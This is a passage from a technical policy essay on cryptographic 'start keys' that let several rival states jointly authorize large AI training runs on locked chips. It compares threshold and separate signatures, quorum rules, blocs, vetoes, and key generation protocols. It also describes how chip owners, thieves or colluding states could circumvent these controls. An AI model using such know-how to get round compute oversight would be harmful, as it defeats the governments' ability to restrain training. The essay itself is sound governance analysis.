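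Shamir's weights also cause trouble because they can be large, and multiplying by a large weight turns small numbers into large ones. Even in the toy example, one weight was 11 out of a possible 16. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) describes an earlier remedy, which hides the large numbers under even larger random noise. The resulting signatures are about 17 kilobytes, and a standard ML-DSA checker rejects them.

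*Mithril* (Celi, Delerue and colleagues, 2026) avoids the weights by giving several participants copies of the same short pieces. This is the padlock method again, so a 5-of-7 rule needs 35 pieces, and each state holds 15 of them. The number of pieces grows quickly as more states join, so the method suits small groups. The paper's performance figures cover up to six signers, while the example has seven states.

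Hash-based signatures are another quantum-resistant option, but threshold signing does not look easier with them. *The Native-Signature Boundary in Post-Quantum Distributed Authorization* (2026) cites a paper whose title describes threshold signing for the standard versions as "expensive".

NIST is collecting threshold schemes of many kinds for public study. It issued the final version of its call in January 2026 and held three rounds of preview talks that year. By 20 November, it had listed 60 entries from these rounds, including FROST and three threshold versions of ML-DSA (Mithril, Quorus and TALUS). The Mithril and TALUS teams have said that patents may apply, which could complicate an international system.

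NIST originally asked for complete submissions, with working code and performance tests, by 19 October 2026. It postponed the decision on deadlines until after the third round of talks, and had still not confirmed them on 20 November. It had planned an initial report for about 2027, which now looks optimistic. That report would not create a standard, since the project's purpose is to gather reference material for future recommendations. States that want a standardized threshold version of ML-DSA will probably have to wait several years.

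Chip designers do not have to wait, however. Brandão and Peralta require threshold versions of NIST's standard signatures to pass the same check as ordinary ones, so a chip that can check ordinary ML-DSA signatures today could also accept jointly made ones later.

### Three designs for the chip

| Design | What the chip needs | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate signatures | Seven public keys and a way to count valid signatures | Shows who approved, and one bug or theft affects one key | More to store and check |
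| One threshold signature | One public key | Small, and the chip does not need to know the list of states | Does not show who signed, and relies on complex joint software |
| Threshold decryption | A missing item that the run needs, and a safe place to keep it | Removing the signature check does not help an attacker | States cannot take the item back |

Separate signatures are the simplest option for the states, because each can sign on its own equipment without exchanging protocol messages with the others. The chip counts how many different states have signed the same request. If a key is stolen, the states can replace it without changing the other six, provided the chip can update its list of keys. The chip should accept a new list only if a quorum has signed it, because otherwise an attacker could substitute seven keys of its own.

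The list can't be updated if the keys are part of the circuit, as in Petrie's design. A stolen key would then remain valid for the life of the chip, and the thief would need only four more signatures. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage. A threshold signature suits these chips better, because the states can issue new shares for the same public key and make the stolen share useless.

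Signature size also matters if every licence has to carry the states' approval. For a rough count, Petrie assumes a thousand security blocks per chip, each needing two licences a day. The example's 100,000 chips would then need 200 million licences a day. One signature per licence, using the smallest ML-DSA signatures, would take up about 480 gigabytes a day. Five per licence would take up 2.4 terabytes, and every block would have to check five times as many signatures. It makes more sense for the states to sign one authorization for the whole run and for machines to issue the short-lived licences under it.

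With threshold decryption, the run needs something encrypted that the states can decrypt only together, so the chip does not check for permission. Brzuska, Klooß and Woo (2025) show that a version published in 1989 meets a basic definition of security, but they found that researchers still disagree about the right definition. To show why this matters, they built a contrived scheme that meets one definition even though a hidden group one member short of the threshold can decrypt everything.

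It is hard to say what the states would withhold, because a developer starting a new model has its own code and data, and the initial weights are just random numbers. The states could encrypt software that the chips need, but after the first approval the developer might copy it and use it for other runs. The design therefore suits chips with secure memory that can use the decrypted item and then erase it. Unlike a chip that only checks signatures, such a chip has to hold a secret that an attacker might extract. Quantum computers are also a more immediate concern for encryption than for signatures, because a rival can record an encrypted file today and decrypt it years later.

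Separate signatures on the authorization look like the best choice for the seven states. Something like flexHEG's guarantee processor would check them against a list of keys that a quorum can update. Each bloc could verify that at least one of its members had approved the run, and the chip could enforce stricter conditions, such as two signatures from each bloc. Some governments may not want their decisions to be visible, especially if they face opposition at home. But rivals who want to hold each other responsible for risky training runs probably need a record of who signed more than they need privacy.

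Separate signatures also let the states use quantum-resistant signatures without waiting for NIST's threshold project. For extra safety, each state could sign with both Ed25519 and ML-DSA-65. Five such pairs take up 16,865 bytes, a trivial amount of data for a 90-day run. A single threshold signature would make more sense if the only available lock were thousands of tiny circuits with permanent keys. The states should then agree on a scheme that makes signing easy to split among them before anyone makes the chips.

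## How many keys should be needed: the arithmetic of the m-of-n rule

Seven states could require four signatures to start a training run, or all seven. A higher number makes it harder for a thief, or for a few dishonest states, to authorize a run that the others would reject. It also lets a smaller group block a run, and makes it more likely that lost keys will leave too few signers to approve anything. Here "key" means either a state's own signing key or its share of a joint one, because the arithmetic is the same for both.

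### Blocking groups and overlapping quorums

If b states refuse to sign, n − b remain, and the run cannot start if n − b is less than m. The smallest group that can block a run therefore has n − m + 1 states. That is three states under the 5-of-7 rule and one under a 7-of-7 rule.

The number of signatures needed to authorize a run and the number of refusals needed to block it always add up to n + 1. With seven states the total is eight, so requiring one more signature makes an authorization harder to forge but means one fewer refusal can block a run. Raising both numbers requires adding states. If an eighth state joined and the rule still required five signatures, blocking a run would take four refusals instead of three, but a thief would also have eight keys to target.

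A larger quorum also means that more states must cheat to authorize contradictory statements. Suppose dishonest states want two versions of the same authorization, with the same serial number, one for the declared cluster and one for a secret cluster. An honest state keeps a record and never signs the same serial number twice. Two quorums need at least 2m signatures between them, but there are only n states, so at least 2m − n states must sign both versions. Under the 5-of-7 rule, that is at least three states. For example, if states 1 to 5 sign one version and states 3 to 7 sign the other, states 3, 4 and 5 have cheated.

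Under a 4-of-7 rule, one cheating state could be enough to produce two contradictory authorizations, because two groups of four can have only one state in common, as states 1 to 4 and states 4 to 7 do. Under a 3-of-7 rule, two groups could sign contradictory authorizations without any state cheating, because the groups need not overlap. In each case, this works only if the honest states in one group do not find out what the other group has signed, so publishing every authorization would make it much harder.

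Suppose that up to f states are dishonest and may either refuse to sign or sign contradictory authorizations. The honest states can approve runs without them if n − f is at least m. The dishonest states cannot get two contradictory authorizations approved if 2m − n is greater than f. With seven states, two of them dishonest, m can be at most 5 for the honest states to approve runs alone and must be above 4.5 to prevent contradictory authorizations, so only 5 works. To withstand three dishonest states, the group would need at least ten members, and with ten it would need a 7-of-10 rule.

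### The odds for seven states

The likelihood of these failures depends on numbers that nobody has, so the inputs below are illustrative assumptions. A state willing to approve a run signs before the deadline with probability 0.9. Each year, a given state has its key stolen with probability 0.05 and permanently loses it with probability 0.02. These events are also assumed to be independent across states, and states are assumed to replace their keys often enough that stolen keys do not accumulate from year to year.

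If something happens to each state with probability p, the binomial formula gives the chance that it happens to exactly k of the seven:

P(k) = C(7,k) × pᵏ × (1−p)⁷⁻ᵏ,

where C(7,k) is the number of ways to choose k states out of seven. A request succeeds under the 5-of-7 rule if five, six or seven states sign in time, so its chance of success is

21 × 0.9⁵ × 0.1² + 7 × 0.9⁶ × 0.1 + 0.9⁷ = 0.124 + 0.372 + 0.478 = 0.974.

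The same sum with p = 0.05 gives the chance that a thief collects five keys. Three lost keys are enough to form a blocking group, because only four states can then sign.

| Rule | States needed to block | Smallest overlap of two quorums | Willing states sign in time | Thief gets a quorum in a year | Too few keys left after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-of-7 | 4 | 1 | 0.997 | 1.9×10^-4 | 5.3×10^-6 |
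| 5-of-7 | 3 | 3 | 0.974 | 6.0×10^-6 | 2.6×10^-4 |
| 6-of-7 | 2 | 5 | 0.850 | 1.0×10^-7 | 7.9×10^-3 |
| 7-of-7 | 1 | 7 | 0.478 | 7.8×10^-10 | 0.13 |

A 7-of-7 rule is almost immune to theft on these assumptions, but more than half of all requests would miss the deadline even though every state was willing to sign. The states would also have a 13% chance each year of losing the ability to approve anything.

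With a single key held by one state, the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.02. The 5-of-7 rule does better on all three. The 6-of-7 rule gets fewer requests approved in time than a single key would, and the 7-of-7 rule is better than a single key only against theft.

The 4-of-7 rule also beats a single key on every measure, and it is the safest of the four rules against delay and loss. But a thief is about 32 times as likely to get a quorum under it as under the 5-of-7 rule, and one dishonest state could help produce contradictory authorizations. In the example, the 4-of-7 rule would also let one bloc approve its own runs with only the neutral state's help. For rivals who want to restrain each other, these faults seem worse than an occasional late approval.

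The three kinds of failure differ greatly in the harm they do. A late signature delays the developer by some days, while a thief with a quorum of keys can authorize any run until the states notice and respond. The harm from lost keys depends on whether the chips accept a new list of keys signed by a quorum. If they do, the states can replace one or two lost keys before more are lost. Under the 5-of-7 rule, once three keys are missing, the other four states can't approve a new list, and the chips will never receive another valid authorization. If the states never replaced lost keys, the chance of losing at least three would rise from 0.026% after one year to about 2.3% after five.

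Each state could keep a backup of its key. Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira point out in *REACTIVE*, a study of the people who hold decryption keys in electronic elections, that backups create new opportunities for theft. If a state keeps one backup, and the original and the backup are lost or stolen independently, its chance of losing the key falls from 2% to 0.04%, but the chance that a thief steals the key rises from 5% to nearly 10%.

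That would be a good trade under a 7-of-7 rule. The yearly chance of losing the ability to sign would fall from 13% to 0.28%, and the chance of a thief getting all seven keys would still be only 8×10^-8. But backups don't make a slow state answer faster, so the chance of approval in time would stay at 0.478.

These results depend heavily on the inputs. If the chance of stealing each key were 10% instead of 5%, the chance of stealing five would be about 29 times as high. If each willing state had an 80% chance of signing in time, only 85% of approvals would arrive in time under the 5-of-7 rule. The table is therefore more useful for comparing rules than for predicting how often any of them would fail. It also leaves out deliberate refusals, which members of a bloc may well make together.

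### The IACR election of 2025

This kind of failure ruined an election at the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main academic body for cryptography. In the autumn of 2025, its members voted for three directors and four officers using Helios, a web-based voting system that encrypts each ballot and adds up the votes while they are still encrypted (IACR, 2025). The three members of the election committee, Francisco Rodríguez-Henríquez, Dario Fiore and Moti Yung, acted as trustees. Each held one secret key, and all three keys were needed to decrypt the totals.

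Voting ran from 17 October to 16 November, according to Turner's *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*. Two trustees then supplied their parts of the decryption. Yung could not, because he had permanently lost his key, which IACR called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". Nobody could read the result, so IACR declared the election void.

IACR explained that the 3-of-3 rule prevented any two trustees from colluding to work out the result or read individual votes. As heise online's *WTF* remarks, the cryptographers seem to have considered this a much greater risk than locking themselves out. The software may have determined the choice, since Connolly, Ptacek and Adrian (2025) note in *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard*, a podcast episode with a voting-security specialist, that Helios had no built-in way to accept two keys out of three. The version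 of IACR's *Bylaws of the International Association For Cryptologic Research* (2025) put to members that October requires an election committee of at least three people but does not mention keys.

Benaloh and colleagues had already described this arrangement as "even more fragile" than a single key, since losing any one of the keys prevents a count. They explain that its appeal is simplicity, because a program of about a dozen lines can generate the keys, and a knowledgeable trustee can read it on the spot. A general m-of-n scheme needs much longer code and several rounds of secret messages between the trustees.

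Helios had worked normally in earlier years, including 2022, when IACR (2022) counted 645 votes. If each trustee has a 2% chance of losing a key, a 3-of-3 rule fails in only about 6% of elections, so an organization could use it for years before anything went wrong.

The rerun started on 21 November, the day IACR announced the failure, and lasted until 20 December, with the same voters and candidates. Any two of the three keys were now to be enough, and the trustees were to have clearer written procedures. Yung resigned as a trustee, and Michel Abdalla, then IACR's president, replaced him. A later copy of IACR's board page lists all seven posts as filled for 2026 to 2028, so the second election apparently succeeded.

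A 2-of-3 rule is easy to make from three ordinary keys. Benaloh and colleagues imagine the trustees sitting around a table, each giving a copy of their key to the person on their left. Everyone then has two keys, and any two people have all three between them.

But any two people can then also cheat. A reader of Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) asked whether this defeated the purpose of having three trustees, and another suggested a 3-of-5 rule instead. With the same assumed risks as for the seven states, the options compare as follows:

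| Rule | Too few keys left to count the votes | Thief gets enough keys to decrypt |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 5.9% | 0.013% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.12% | 0.73% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.008% | 0.12% |

By moving to 2-of-3, IACR would have cut the risk of loss about fiftyfold and raised the risk of theft nearly sixtyfold. Collusion would have its own probability, but the change would make it more likely too. The 3-of-5 rule has lower risks of both loss and theft than 2-of-3, and cheating still takes three people, as it did under the original 3-of-3 rule. The risk of theft is higher than under 3-of-3 because there are ten possible groups of three instead of one.

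IACR's choice was still reasonable. It lost a month of voting, which it could repeat, and two trustees are probably enough to deter cheating in an association whose members know each other. The seven states have much more reason to expect cheating and might be unable to start again, so they have a stronger case for extra key holders.

### One flaw in every device

The binomial formula is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose all seven states keep their keys in the same model of signing device, and each year there is a 1% chance that an attacker finds a flaw that exposes every key. The chance of a stolen quorum is then at least 1% a year under any of the four rules. That is about 1,700 times the 5-of-7 figure in the table, so almost all of the risk under that rule comes from the shared flaw, which the table leaves out. Engineers call the loss of several keys to a single flaw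 a common-cause failure.

Elections already have this problem. Benaloh and colleagues report that trustees typically all run identical software, often on equipment from a single supplier. A corrupted device could show a trustee everything they expect to see while leaking every secret. Ideally, each trustee would bring their own hardware and independently written software, but Benaloh and colleagues consider this unlikely to become common because few trustees have the tools or expertise.

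States are better placed to use devices of different designs, since many employ cryptographers and rival blocs have good reason to avoid each other's equipment. Smaller states may still buy from an ally, and several of the seven keys could then be stored in devices of the same design.

Under the 5-of-7 rule, no more than two states should share a design, so seven states need at least four designs. If three states shared one, a software update that erased their keys would leave too few to sign, even though an attacker would need five keys to forge an approval. If each design independently has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, and the other risks stay the same, the yearly chance of a stolen quorum falls from 1% with one design to about 9×10^-5 with four. With seven designs it would be 1.4×10^-5, so four provide most of the benefit.

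Using four designs instead of one raises the chance that some device has a flaw from 1% to about 4% a year. But one flaw then exposes at most two keys, and the attacker still has to steal three more.

Real designs are seldom fully independent. Two manufacturers may use the same open-source library or buy chips from the same factory, and programmers working separately can make the same mistake, as the flaws in threshold ECDSA software suggest. If one contractor services the devices of five states, one bribed engineer might be able to copy a quorum of keys. Separate devices also offer no protection if someone breaks the signature scheme that all the states use.

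Benaloh and colleagues suggest using secure hardware to make up for trustees' lack of expertise. A device could produce an attestation, a signed report of what software it is running, for outside experts to check. This would help states inspect each other's equipment, but if every device relied on the same manufacturer's attestation, that manufacturer would become another common point of failure.

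Thefts can also cluster without a shared flaw, if one capable attacker goes after all the keys. Suppose that in nine years out of ten nobody capable tries to steal the keys, while in the tenth a strong intelligence service gets each key with probability one half. The average risk per key is still 5% a year, but the chance of a stolen quorum is now 0.1 × 29/128, or about 2.3% a year. Using different devices would make the attacker's job harder, because a method that worked on one might fail on the next, but seven break-ins by the same service would still not be independent.

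If all seven states use the same device design, adding a second design helps more than requiring a sixth signature. Moving from 5-of-7 to 6-of-7 would leave the chance that a thief gets enough keys at about 1% and cut timely approvals from 97% to 85%. Keeping 5-of-7 but giving three states a different device would reduce that chance to about 0.17% without changing the approval rate.

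## Who holds the keys: vetoes, blocs and states that do not answer

The arithmetic so far treats the seven states as interchangeable, but their alliances also matter. Under the 5-of-7 rule, either bloc can stop a run if all three of its members refuse, but two refusals are not enough. For example, bloc A and the neutral state hold four keys between them, so they need only one more from bloc B.

If a thief has a 5% chance of stealing any given key in a year, bloc A's chance of getting at least one of the three is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Because bloc A already has four keys, its chance of completing a quorum is more than 20,000 times the earlier figure of six in a million, which was for a thief who starts with none. Bloc A may not need a thief, since it could bribe or threaten one of bloc B's weaker members.

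### Nested and weighted rules

A nested rule counts signatures within each group separately. For the seven states, it could require two of the three members of each bloc. Bloc A would then have to steal two of bloc B's keys, and its chance of doing so in a year is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.007,

or 0.7%. If each willing state signs in time with probability 0.9, each bloc produces its two signatures with probability 0.972. Both blocs do so with probability 0.972² = 0.945, slightly below the 0.974 of the 5-of-7 rule.

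This rule gives the neutral state no say. It also needs only four signatures, which makes an outside thief about nine times as likely to get a quorum as under 5-of-7. The states can fix both problems by requiring two signatures from each bloc and five in total. The neutral state can then supply the fifth signature when each bloc provides only two.

Another option is to give some states more votes than others. The leading state in each bloc might have three votes and the other five states one each. If a run needed nine of the eleven votes, either leader could block it alone, because the remaining states have only eight. The table compares these rules using the same assumed risks as before.

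| Rule | Smallest blocking group | Bloc A and the neutral state steal what they lack in a year | Willing states sign in time | Outside thief gets a quorum in a year | Too few keys left after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-of-7 | Any three states | 14% | 0.974 | 6.0×10^-6 | 0.026% |
| Two from each bloc | Two states in one bloc | 0.7% | 0.945 | 5.3×10^-5 | 0.24% |
| Two from each bloc, five in total | Two states in one bloc | 0.7% | 0.939 | 4.3×10^-6 | 0.24% |
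| Nine of eleven votes | Either leader | 5% | 0.803 | 2.9×10^-6 | 4.0% |

Requiring two keys from each bloc and five in total looks like the best rule for rivals. It protects each bloc from the other much better than a 5-of-7 rule, protects slightly better against outsiders, and delays few requests. But losing two keys in the same bloc would block all training runs, so the states would have to replace a lost key quickly.

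In cryptography, an access structure is the full list of groups that may authorize something. It can be any list, as long as adding a state to an authorized group never makes the group unauthorized. An m-of-n rule is the simplest case.

If the states sign separately, the chip only has to check the list of signatures. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second flexHEG report, includes a short program that approves software updates by counting valid signatures. More complex rules could replace the count.

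Some approval rules are harder to build into a shared key. Weighted votes are easy, since a state with three votes can hold three of Shamir's shares. But no set of weights can reproduce a rule that requires two states from each bloc. Suppose each state in bloc A has weight a and each state in bloc B has weight b. Two states from each bloc weigh 2a + 2b, and the rule permits that group. It forbids groups with three states from one bloc and one from the other, which weigh 3a + b and a + 3b. Those two weights average 2a + 2b, so at least one of the forbidden groups weighs at least as much as the permitted group and would pass too. Varying the weights within a bloc doesn't help.

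The states can instead split the key into two random parts that add up to it, one for each bloc. With the toy key 7, the parts could be 15 and 9, since their sum, 24, leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 17. Each bloc then splits its part among its members under a 2-of-3 rule. The padlock method can handle any access structure, including the one that also requires five signatures, though the number of pieces may grow quickly. The published FROST specification covers only plain m-of-n rules, so a nested version would need its own protocol and security review.

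### Which states would insist on a veto

Even the best rule in the table would let bloc B's two junior members approve a run over their leader's objection, which a great power is unlikely to accept. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the third report in the flexHEG series, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect major states to demand a veto. Their analysis concerns changes to the rules on all flexHEG chips, and only part of it applies to approving single runs.

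Aarne and Petrie's basic design has a small set of approvers, probably major states or blocs, who must all sign every change. The alternative is a k-of-n vote, in which some states might have several votes. They worry that a large enough majority could target one state by slowing down a type of chip or model used mainly there, perhaps to force a leading developer to share its technology. Each major state would therefore bargain for enough votes to block changes alone.

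They put the number of votes needed to block at n − k, which is one too low. Under any k-of-n rule, blocking takes n − k + 1 votes, which is why each leader in the table has three of the eleven.

Aarne and Petrie also see an argument for letting a supermajority overrule one state, as a check on concentrated power. States might agree to this if they were unsure which of them would be overruled. The United States and China probably know too much about their own positions to be that unsure.

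A veto over new rules protects a state's freedom to use its own chips, whereas a veto over training runs lets it stop other states' projects but doesn't help it get its own approved. A government that mainly wants to keep training should therefore prefer a rule that requires few signatures. For operating licences, Aarne and Petrie suggest accepting a signature from any one of several major states, so a chip would stop only if all of them refused. None of these states could then be shut down by the others, but each would be free to approve whatever it likes.

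If every state must agree to a new restriction, the most risk-tolerant state decides how strict the rules can be, and a larger group is more likely to include a very tolerant one. But if every state must agree to a training run, the most cautious state decides whether it goes ahead. Under the 5-of-7 rule, the third most cautious state decides, because a run can go ahead despite two refusals. The same applies to a proposal to loosen the rules, for example by raising the compute threshold.

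Smaller states have little reason to join if only great powers hold keys. Aarne and Petrie suggest giving them a collective seat. In the example, five small states could share the neutral state's seat under a 3-of-5 rule. On the assumed figures, the chance that the seat signs in time would rise from 0.9 to 0.991, and the yearly chance of theft would fall from 5% to 0.12%. But the small states would first have to agree among themselves, and these figures assume that they all want to sign.

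Scher and colleagues would put fewer states in charge. In their draft treaty, an Executive Council governs the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Other powerful states could join the council later, and the wider coalition would admit as many countries as possible. Scher and colleagues want changes to require the consent of only a few parties, so that the agreement can adapt quickly. A small council would make decisions easier, but most members of the coalition would have no key and would have to trust the states that did.

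Existing international bodies have made similar choices. The UN Security Council has fifteen members, and a substantive decision needs nine votes in favour and no veto from the five permanent members. If all members vote yes or no, the rule is equivalent to giving each permanent member seven votes and each elected member one, and requiring 39 of the 45. If one permanent member votes no, the other fourteen members have only 38 votes together, so the decision fails.

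The Council of the European Union uses a double majority for most decisions. At least 55% of member states, currently 15 of 27, must vote in favour, and they must represent at least 65% of the EU's population. A blocking minority must include at least four states, so three large ones can't block a measure alone even if they have more than 35% of the population. This rule suits countries that are willing to be outvoted because they cooperate on many other things. Rivals deciding on each other's training runs are more like the permanent members of the UN Security Council, who each hold a veto.

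### When a state does not answer

If a chip cannot start a run until it receives signatures, a state that does not reply has the same effect as one that refuses. This default is the easiest to build and the hardest to cheat. It favours states that want to block runs, because they can do so without giving a reason or even replying. A state that is behind in AI might ignore every request, because it loses little when frontier training stops. Developers and host states bear the loss, as their chips sit idle.

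With separate signatures, everyone can at least see who has not signed. The treaty could require each state to approve or refuse within 30 days and to explain any refusal. Persistent silence would then be a breach that other states could punish, though this would not itself start the run.

Default approval would favour developers. For instance, a run could start after 30 days unless three states objected. But the chip's owner controls which messages reach it. Petrie and colleagues point out that an owner could block any "stop" signal, so the only reliable way to switch a chip off remotely is to stop renewing its permission. A developer could block objections in the same way. The chip would therefore need a signed statement that too few objections had arrived, and whoever signed it would in effect hold a master key.

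Lowering the number of required signatures after a deadline has a different flaw. If the number fell from five to four after 60 days, bloc A and the neutral state could approve any run by waiting.

In 1950, while the Soviet Union was boycotting the Security Council over China's seat, the Council authorized military help for South Korea without a Soviet vote. The Council also does not count an abstention by a permanent member as a veto. A chip could likewise accept a signed abstention from a state with a veto, provided enough others approved. This would let a government allow a run without endorsing it, but it would do nothing about a state that never replied.

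Deadlock over flexHEG's general rules is more dangerous than deadlock over a single new run. In Aarne and Petrie's design, each version of the chips' software expires after a set time, for example three months, so that owners have to install the latest rules. If the approvers cannot agree on a replacement, every chip locks. One approver could withhold approval to extort concessions. If it had found a way around the lock on its own chips, it could refuse to approve any update and shut down everyone else's.

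They would therefore let a majority extend the life of the current version. This stops any one approver from forcing its terms on the others by refusing an extension, although with only three approvers, any two could still do this to the third. Letting a single approver grant extensions would avoid this but would risk double signing, where a state agrees to stricter rules and secretly extends the old ones for itself.

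For training, an extension helps only a run that already has approval. The authorization for the example run expires after 120 days. If a power failure left the developer ten days short, four of the seven states could allow more time. They should not be able to increase the compute budget, because bloc A and the neutral state could then keep enlarging a run that bloc B had approved at a smaller size. Even an extension of time alone favours the developer over states that have changed their minds since signing.

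Deadlock would do less damage if some computing were always permitted. Chips whose permission had expired could still work in small clusters or run specific models and simulations that the states had already approved. Ordinary users would benefit most, since a dispute over frontier training would no longer cut off the services they rely on. Aarne and Petrie think this guarantee could also make voting without a veto more acceptable to states that might be outvoted, but they doubt that major states would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

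A start key already has a partial baseline, because runs below the threshold need no approval. But if the chips also need regular licences or software updates for ordinary work, the baseline has to cover that work too. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that nobody could patch a flaw in a permanent baseline without the users' cooperation. The level is also hard to choose, because a generous baseline might permit dangerous training and a very strict one would be almost as bad as none.

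Aarne and Petrie also consider accepting the veto instead of trying to weaken it. AI development could affect everyone and perhaps threaten human survival, so requiring the consent of all major stakeholders may be right. This would be more practical if research chips were separate from those that run finished models, because a veto would then stop new development without interrupting existing services.

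The argument is stronger for a start key than for general rules, since a blocked run leaves the world with the models it already has. But it depends on states using their vetoes to prevent dangerous runs. They might instead trade votes, with each bloc approving the other's projects regardless of the risks, or demand unrelated concessions for their signatures. A state that had secretly broken its own locks could train freely while vetoing everyone else's runs. Giving vetoes to the blocs, with two signatures required from each, would at least prevent one small state from blocking a run alone.

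### Adding and removing states

The initial group of keyholders need not be permanent. In his talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025), who originated the design, calls for a "quorum to change the quorum". A few states, or even one, could set up the system and later share control with others without making new chips.

The rule for changing the membership has to be at least as strict as the rule for approving runs. If four of the seven states could change the list of keys, bloc A and the neutral state could expel bloc B and then approve any run. Even a 5-of-7 rule may be too weak for membership changes, because bloc A and the neutral state could use one stolen key not only to approve a run but to replace the list and keep control permanently. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* allows different numbers of signatures for different kinds of change, so the states could use 5-of-7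 for runs and, for membership changes, also require two signatures from each bloc.

Admitting a state can remove a bloc's veto. If an eighth state friendly to bloc A joined and the rule still required five signatures, bloc A, the neutral state and the newcomer could approve runs without bloc B. To preserve bloc B's veto, the states would have to raise the requirement to six. When the Security Council grew from eleven members to fifteen in 1965, the number of votes needed rose from seven to nine. A rule that requires two signatures from each bloc is more stable, because any number of neutral states can join without weakening either bloc's veto.

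Changing the members of a threshold group also means giving new shares to the states that remain or join. With separate signatures, the chip needs only a new list, but its owner might refuse to install one that removed a friendly state. Licences could solve this by specifying the oldest version of the list that a chip may use. But if licences lasted three months, an owner could ignore a change for up to three months.

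Expelling a state would be difficult under any rule that protects the blocs, since two members of its own bloc would have to agree. They probably would if the state's government had collapsed or lost its key, but they might well protect an ally that had cheated. The UN Charter similarly protects the five permanent members, who must all ratify any amendment.

States may also want to leave. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a five-year agreement with a possible two-year extension. States could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build. The withdrawal clause would let signatories respond if an outsider started to catch up, and Finke would leave it out if no outsider had a realistic chance of doing so.

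Finke assumes that signatories cannot physically halt each other's training. A start key would let them do so, and a state that left the treaty would still have locked chips. It would have to break the locks, build new chips without them, or persuade the remaining states to unlock the old ones. Aarne and Petrie count this as an advantage of rules enforced by chips, because a slow exit gives other states time to react. It also gives a government good reason to hesitate before joining. Even if the treaty expired, the chips would stay locked unless the states had programmed an end date into them or signed a final update.

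A state's departure also creates a problem, because chips must either accept or reject its key even if the other states disagree about whether it has left. Diplomats can leave such a disagreement unresolved for decades. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many other members still don't recognize the withdrawal. The states could agree in advance that an empty seat passes to another member of the same bloc.

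Dalrymple also wants updates to be able to permanently rule out certain future policies, so that states can make credible promises. Aarne and Petrie warn that broad principles, such as never disadvantaging a particular state, are hard to write as precise technical rules. A promise about keys is easier to write. For example, the chips could permanently require two of a bloc's three current keys to replace any key in that bloc, so that bloc A could never rewrite bloc B's part of the list. But if bloc B lost two keys, nobody could ever restore its seats, and the chips would never accept another large run.

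## Creating the key and signing with it

With separate signatures, each state can create its own key pair and give the others the public key. A joint key is harder to create. If a dealer generated the key and gave each state a share, the dealer would know the whole key and could never prove that it had kept no copy. A neutral state or an international body would be no safer as the dealer, because every capable intelligence service would try to break into the room where it worked. The FROST specification does not prescribe how to create the key and describes only the dealer method, in an appendix, so rival states would have to add a different method.

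### A joint key without a dealer

In distributed key generation, every state acts as the dealer of its own secret. Benaloh and colleagues outline a version by the cryptographer Torben Pedersen, which several voting systems have adapted. Each state picks a random number, draws a random curve through it as in Shamir's scheme, and privately sends every other state one point on the curve. Each state then adds the points it received to the one it kept, and the total is its share of the joint key. The joint key is the sum of all the random numbers, but nobody ever calculates that sum.

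With three states, a 2-of-3 rule and the same arithmetic modulo 17 as before, the curves are straight lines:

| Dealer and line | Point for state 1 | Point for state 2 | Point for state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1: 4 + 3x | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| State 2: 9 + 5x | 14 | 2 | 7 |
| State 3: 11 + 4x | 15 | 2 | 6 |
| Final key share | 2 | 14 | 9 |

The secrets 4, 9 and 11 add up to 24, which is 7 modulo 17, the toy key from earlier. Any two shares determine this key. For example, states 1 and 2 hold the shares 2 and 14. Their weights are 2 and −1, which gives 2·2 − 1·14 = −10, or 7 modulo 17.

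A dishonest dealer might send points that do not lie on one line, so that some pairs of states could sign and others could not. Paul Feldman published a check against this in 1987. Each dealer commits to its line by publishing the coefficients in the disguised form used for public keys, as powers of 8 modulo 103. State 1 publishes 79 (8⁴) and 100 (8³). State 2 has received the point 10, so it computes 8¹⁰ and gets 93. The point should equal 4 + 3·2, so the result should match 79 × 100², which is also 93. If state 1 had sent 11, state 2 would have gotten 23 and known that the point was wrong.

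State 2 would then complain publicly, and state 1 would have to publish the disputed point for everyone to check. If state 1 could not produce a valid point, the others would leave out its contribution. If no contribution is left out, the states multiply the disguised secrets, 79 × 76 × 23, and get 72, the toy public key.

Under the 5-of-7 rule, each state would publish five disguised coefficients and send six private points, so the seven states would send 42 points in all. This is very little work for a computer. In Shoup's simpler scheme, dealers encrypt the points in a way that lets others verify them, which should prevent many disputes.

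### How dishonest states could bias or seize the key

In 1999, Rosario Gennaro, Stanislaw Jarecki, Hugo Krawczyk and Tal Rabin found that cheating participants could influence Pedersen's key. Suppose two states collude, and one sends bad points to just enough other states to be one complaint short of exclusion. By then all the disguised secrets are public, so the pair can work out the joint public key with and without that state's contribution. Suppose they want a key whose last binary digit is 0. If the full key ends in 0, they do nothing. Otherwise the accomplice also complains, which excludes its partner. With two keys to choose from, their chance of getting a 0 rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

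Gennaro and his co-authors prevent the bias by settling who takes part before anyone can calculate the key. The states first publish commitments that completely hide their numbers, then deal with all complaints, and only then reveal the disguised secrets. A state that refuses to reveal its own cannot drop out, because under the 5-of-7 rule any five cooperating states can pool their points and rebuild its number. The bias is a fairly small problem for a start key, since it does not reveal the secret key, and the same four researchers later showed that Schnorr signatures can remain secure despite it.

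Benaloh and colleagues describe a much more serious attack. Pedersen designed his protocol for groups of at least 2m − 1 members. For m = 5 that means nine states, but the example has only seven. Suppose the three members of bloc A collude, and one of them waits until everyone else has published. That member then creates its own key pair and publishes the value that makes the joint public key equal to its own public key.

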